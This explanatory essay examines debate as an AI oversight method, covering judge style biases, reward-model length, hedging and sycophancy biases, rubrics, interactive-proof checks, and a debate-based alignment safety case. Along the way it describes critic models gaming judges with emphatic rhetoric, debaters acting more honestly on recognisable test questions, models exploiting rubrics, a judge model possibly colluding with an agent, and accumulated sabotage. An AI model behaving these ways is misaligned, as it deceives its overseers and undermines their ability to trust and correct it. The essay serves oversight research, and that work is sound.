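Auditors can test only the styles they think of, so they should look for habits that become more common during training. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team describes a critic that used bold text and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". An audit could add this style to a sound objection and an unsound one, and compare the verdicts.

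### Whether removing style removes clarity

Lists and longer explanations often help people understand an argument, so penalising them could make true answers harder to follow, or favour short wrong answers over long right ones.

There is already some evidence of overcorrection. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a right answer nearly three times as long. An older reward model chose the right answer over the wrong one more often when the right answer was long than when it was concise. Several newer models, which developers had trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, chose the right answer less often when it was long.

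Fein and colleagues therefore want rewards to be independent of length when answers are equally correct, not in general, so that a wrong answer can't win because of its length. Editing the reward models reduced this problem and did little harm, but the benefit was also small. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On a broader benchmark, it fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

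Hedging shows why a reward model shouldn't simply ignore style. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank answers in this order:

right and direct, right but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and direct

A hedge should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. Before editing, all five reward models scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. The edit reduced this bias, but sycophancy was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer, reward models that could otherwise identify the right one favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models agree less with users who were right.

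For debates, the swapped-style audit could separate clarity from rhetoric if it also tested debates where both sides or neither side used the style. If judges are more accurate when both sides use numbered lists, the lists help them follow the arguments, and developers could require lists from everyone. If a style only moves verdicts towards whoever uses it, developers could remove it with little loss. This approach would be more precise than a word limit, which can also cut useful criticism.

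### Tracking wins and accuracy together

A debater's win rate is weak evidence of whether training is working. When two copies of a model debate, one of them always wins, so their average win rate stays at 50% whether or not they are honest. A solver facing a critic may win more often because its solutions have improved or because the judge has become easier to fool. The DeepMind team could tell which had happened only because it knew the correct answers.

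Developers should also record what judges believe before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did. Otherwise they may credit the debate for answers the judges already knew, and they can't count how many judges it corrected and how many it misled.

Success on questions with known answers may not carry over to other questions. The DeepMind team warns in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that value judgements and ambiguous questions may behave differently. The team checked only final answers, so a solution with faulty reasoning could count as correct. They also can't fully explain why debate kept the judge reliable, so it is hard to predict where else debate would work. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit of debate extended to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is not good evidence of a benefit there.

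A debater might also recognise test questions and argue more honestly on them. Developers could mix questions with known answers among open ones and make them look alike. The underlying difference would remain, since people have managed to answer only one of the two groups.

### Giving judges rubrics and evidence

Liu and colleagues suggest a rubric that has judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before giving a verdict, but they didn't test one. They borrow the idea from competitive debating and from research on courtroom judges. In their detective experiment, participants who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But nobody told these participants what to focus on, so they may have been better judges anyway, or judged stories with clearer physical evidence.

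The experiment with reasoning judges tested rubrics only on model judges that didn't reason. Rubrics written by the large model raised an untrained judge's agreement with it from 41.7 to 60.9. After training, the judge scored 89.7 with rubrics and 87.8 without. Language models trained against the judge with rubrics still learned to exploit it. A rubric can help a judge notice what matters, but a model trained against that judge can learn to meet the rubric without doing the task.

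Researchers could test a rubric by giving it to a random half of the human judges in a swapped-style audit. A good rubric should raise accuracy and reduce the effect of style. There is better evidence for asking judges to work out the disputed step before they read the arguments, but only for judges who are able to work it out.

A stricter approach is to ignore the overall impression an argument makes and count only the checks it passes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random and comparing them with fixed records. A false claim has a known chance of failing each check, however well the model argues.

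More checks catch more false claims but also give true claims more chances to fail by mistake. For example, each check might expose a false claim at least half the time, while a person wrongly fails a true claim on 5% of checks.

| Checks a claim must pass | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |

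Zhang and colleagues proved more general versions of these limits but didn't test them with people. Their method also requires checks with known error rates, which most arguments on ChangeMyView don't provide.

### What a safety case would assume about judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers would have to show that the agent has learned to debate well, that debating well requires giving mostly correct answers, that continued training keeps its error rate low during use, and that the remaining errors can't cause serious harm.

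People couldn't judge every debate, so a model would imitate their judgements. The argument needs limits on how often people are systematically wrong and how often the model's judgements differ from theirs. If people are wrong on at most 4% of questions and the model differs from them on at most 2%, the model is wrong on at most 6%. These limits have to hold for the questions that trained debaters steer towards, not just for a random sample. The 8.6-point effect of style in the detective experiment is an example of a systematic error that the argument would have to rule out or limit.

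Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring people's errors in trial debates on questions with known answers. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to other questions, that people may have unnoticed biases, and that it is unclear how low the error rate must be. The model that imitates people might also deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Even honest judges who see only the final step of a debate could miss that a debater used a word in different senses earlier.

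Even a low error rate matters over many actions, since an agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% will make about ten bad ones. Under the sketch's worst-case assumption, these actions work together towards sabotage, so the setting is safe only if sabotage would take considerably more than ten. The sketch also requires the agent's final research paper to pass several debates in a row, which protects against random mistakes by the judge but not systematic ones.

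To reduce systematic error, Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements. They also consider letting debaters block claims that people are likely to be biased about. Both measures limit what the system can be used for, and debaters might learn to block fair questions they would lose. The researchers conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on alignment safety cases for trying to justify systems after developers have built them. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For debate, this would mean auditing judges while developers design the system, and repeating the audits as debaters learn new ways to persuade.
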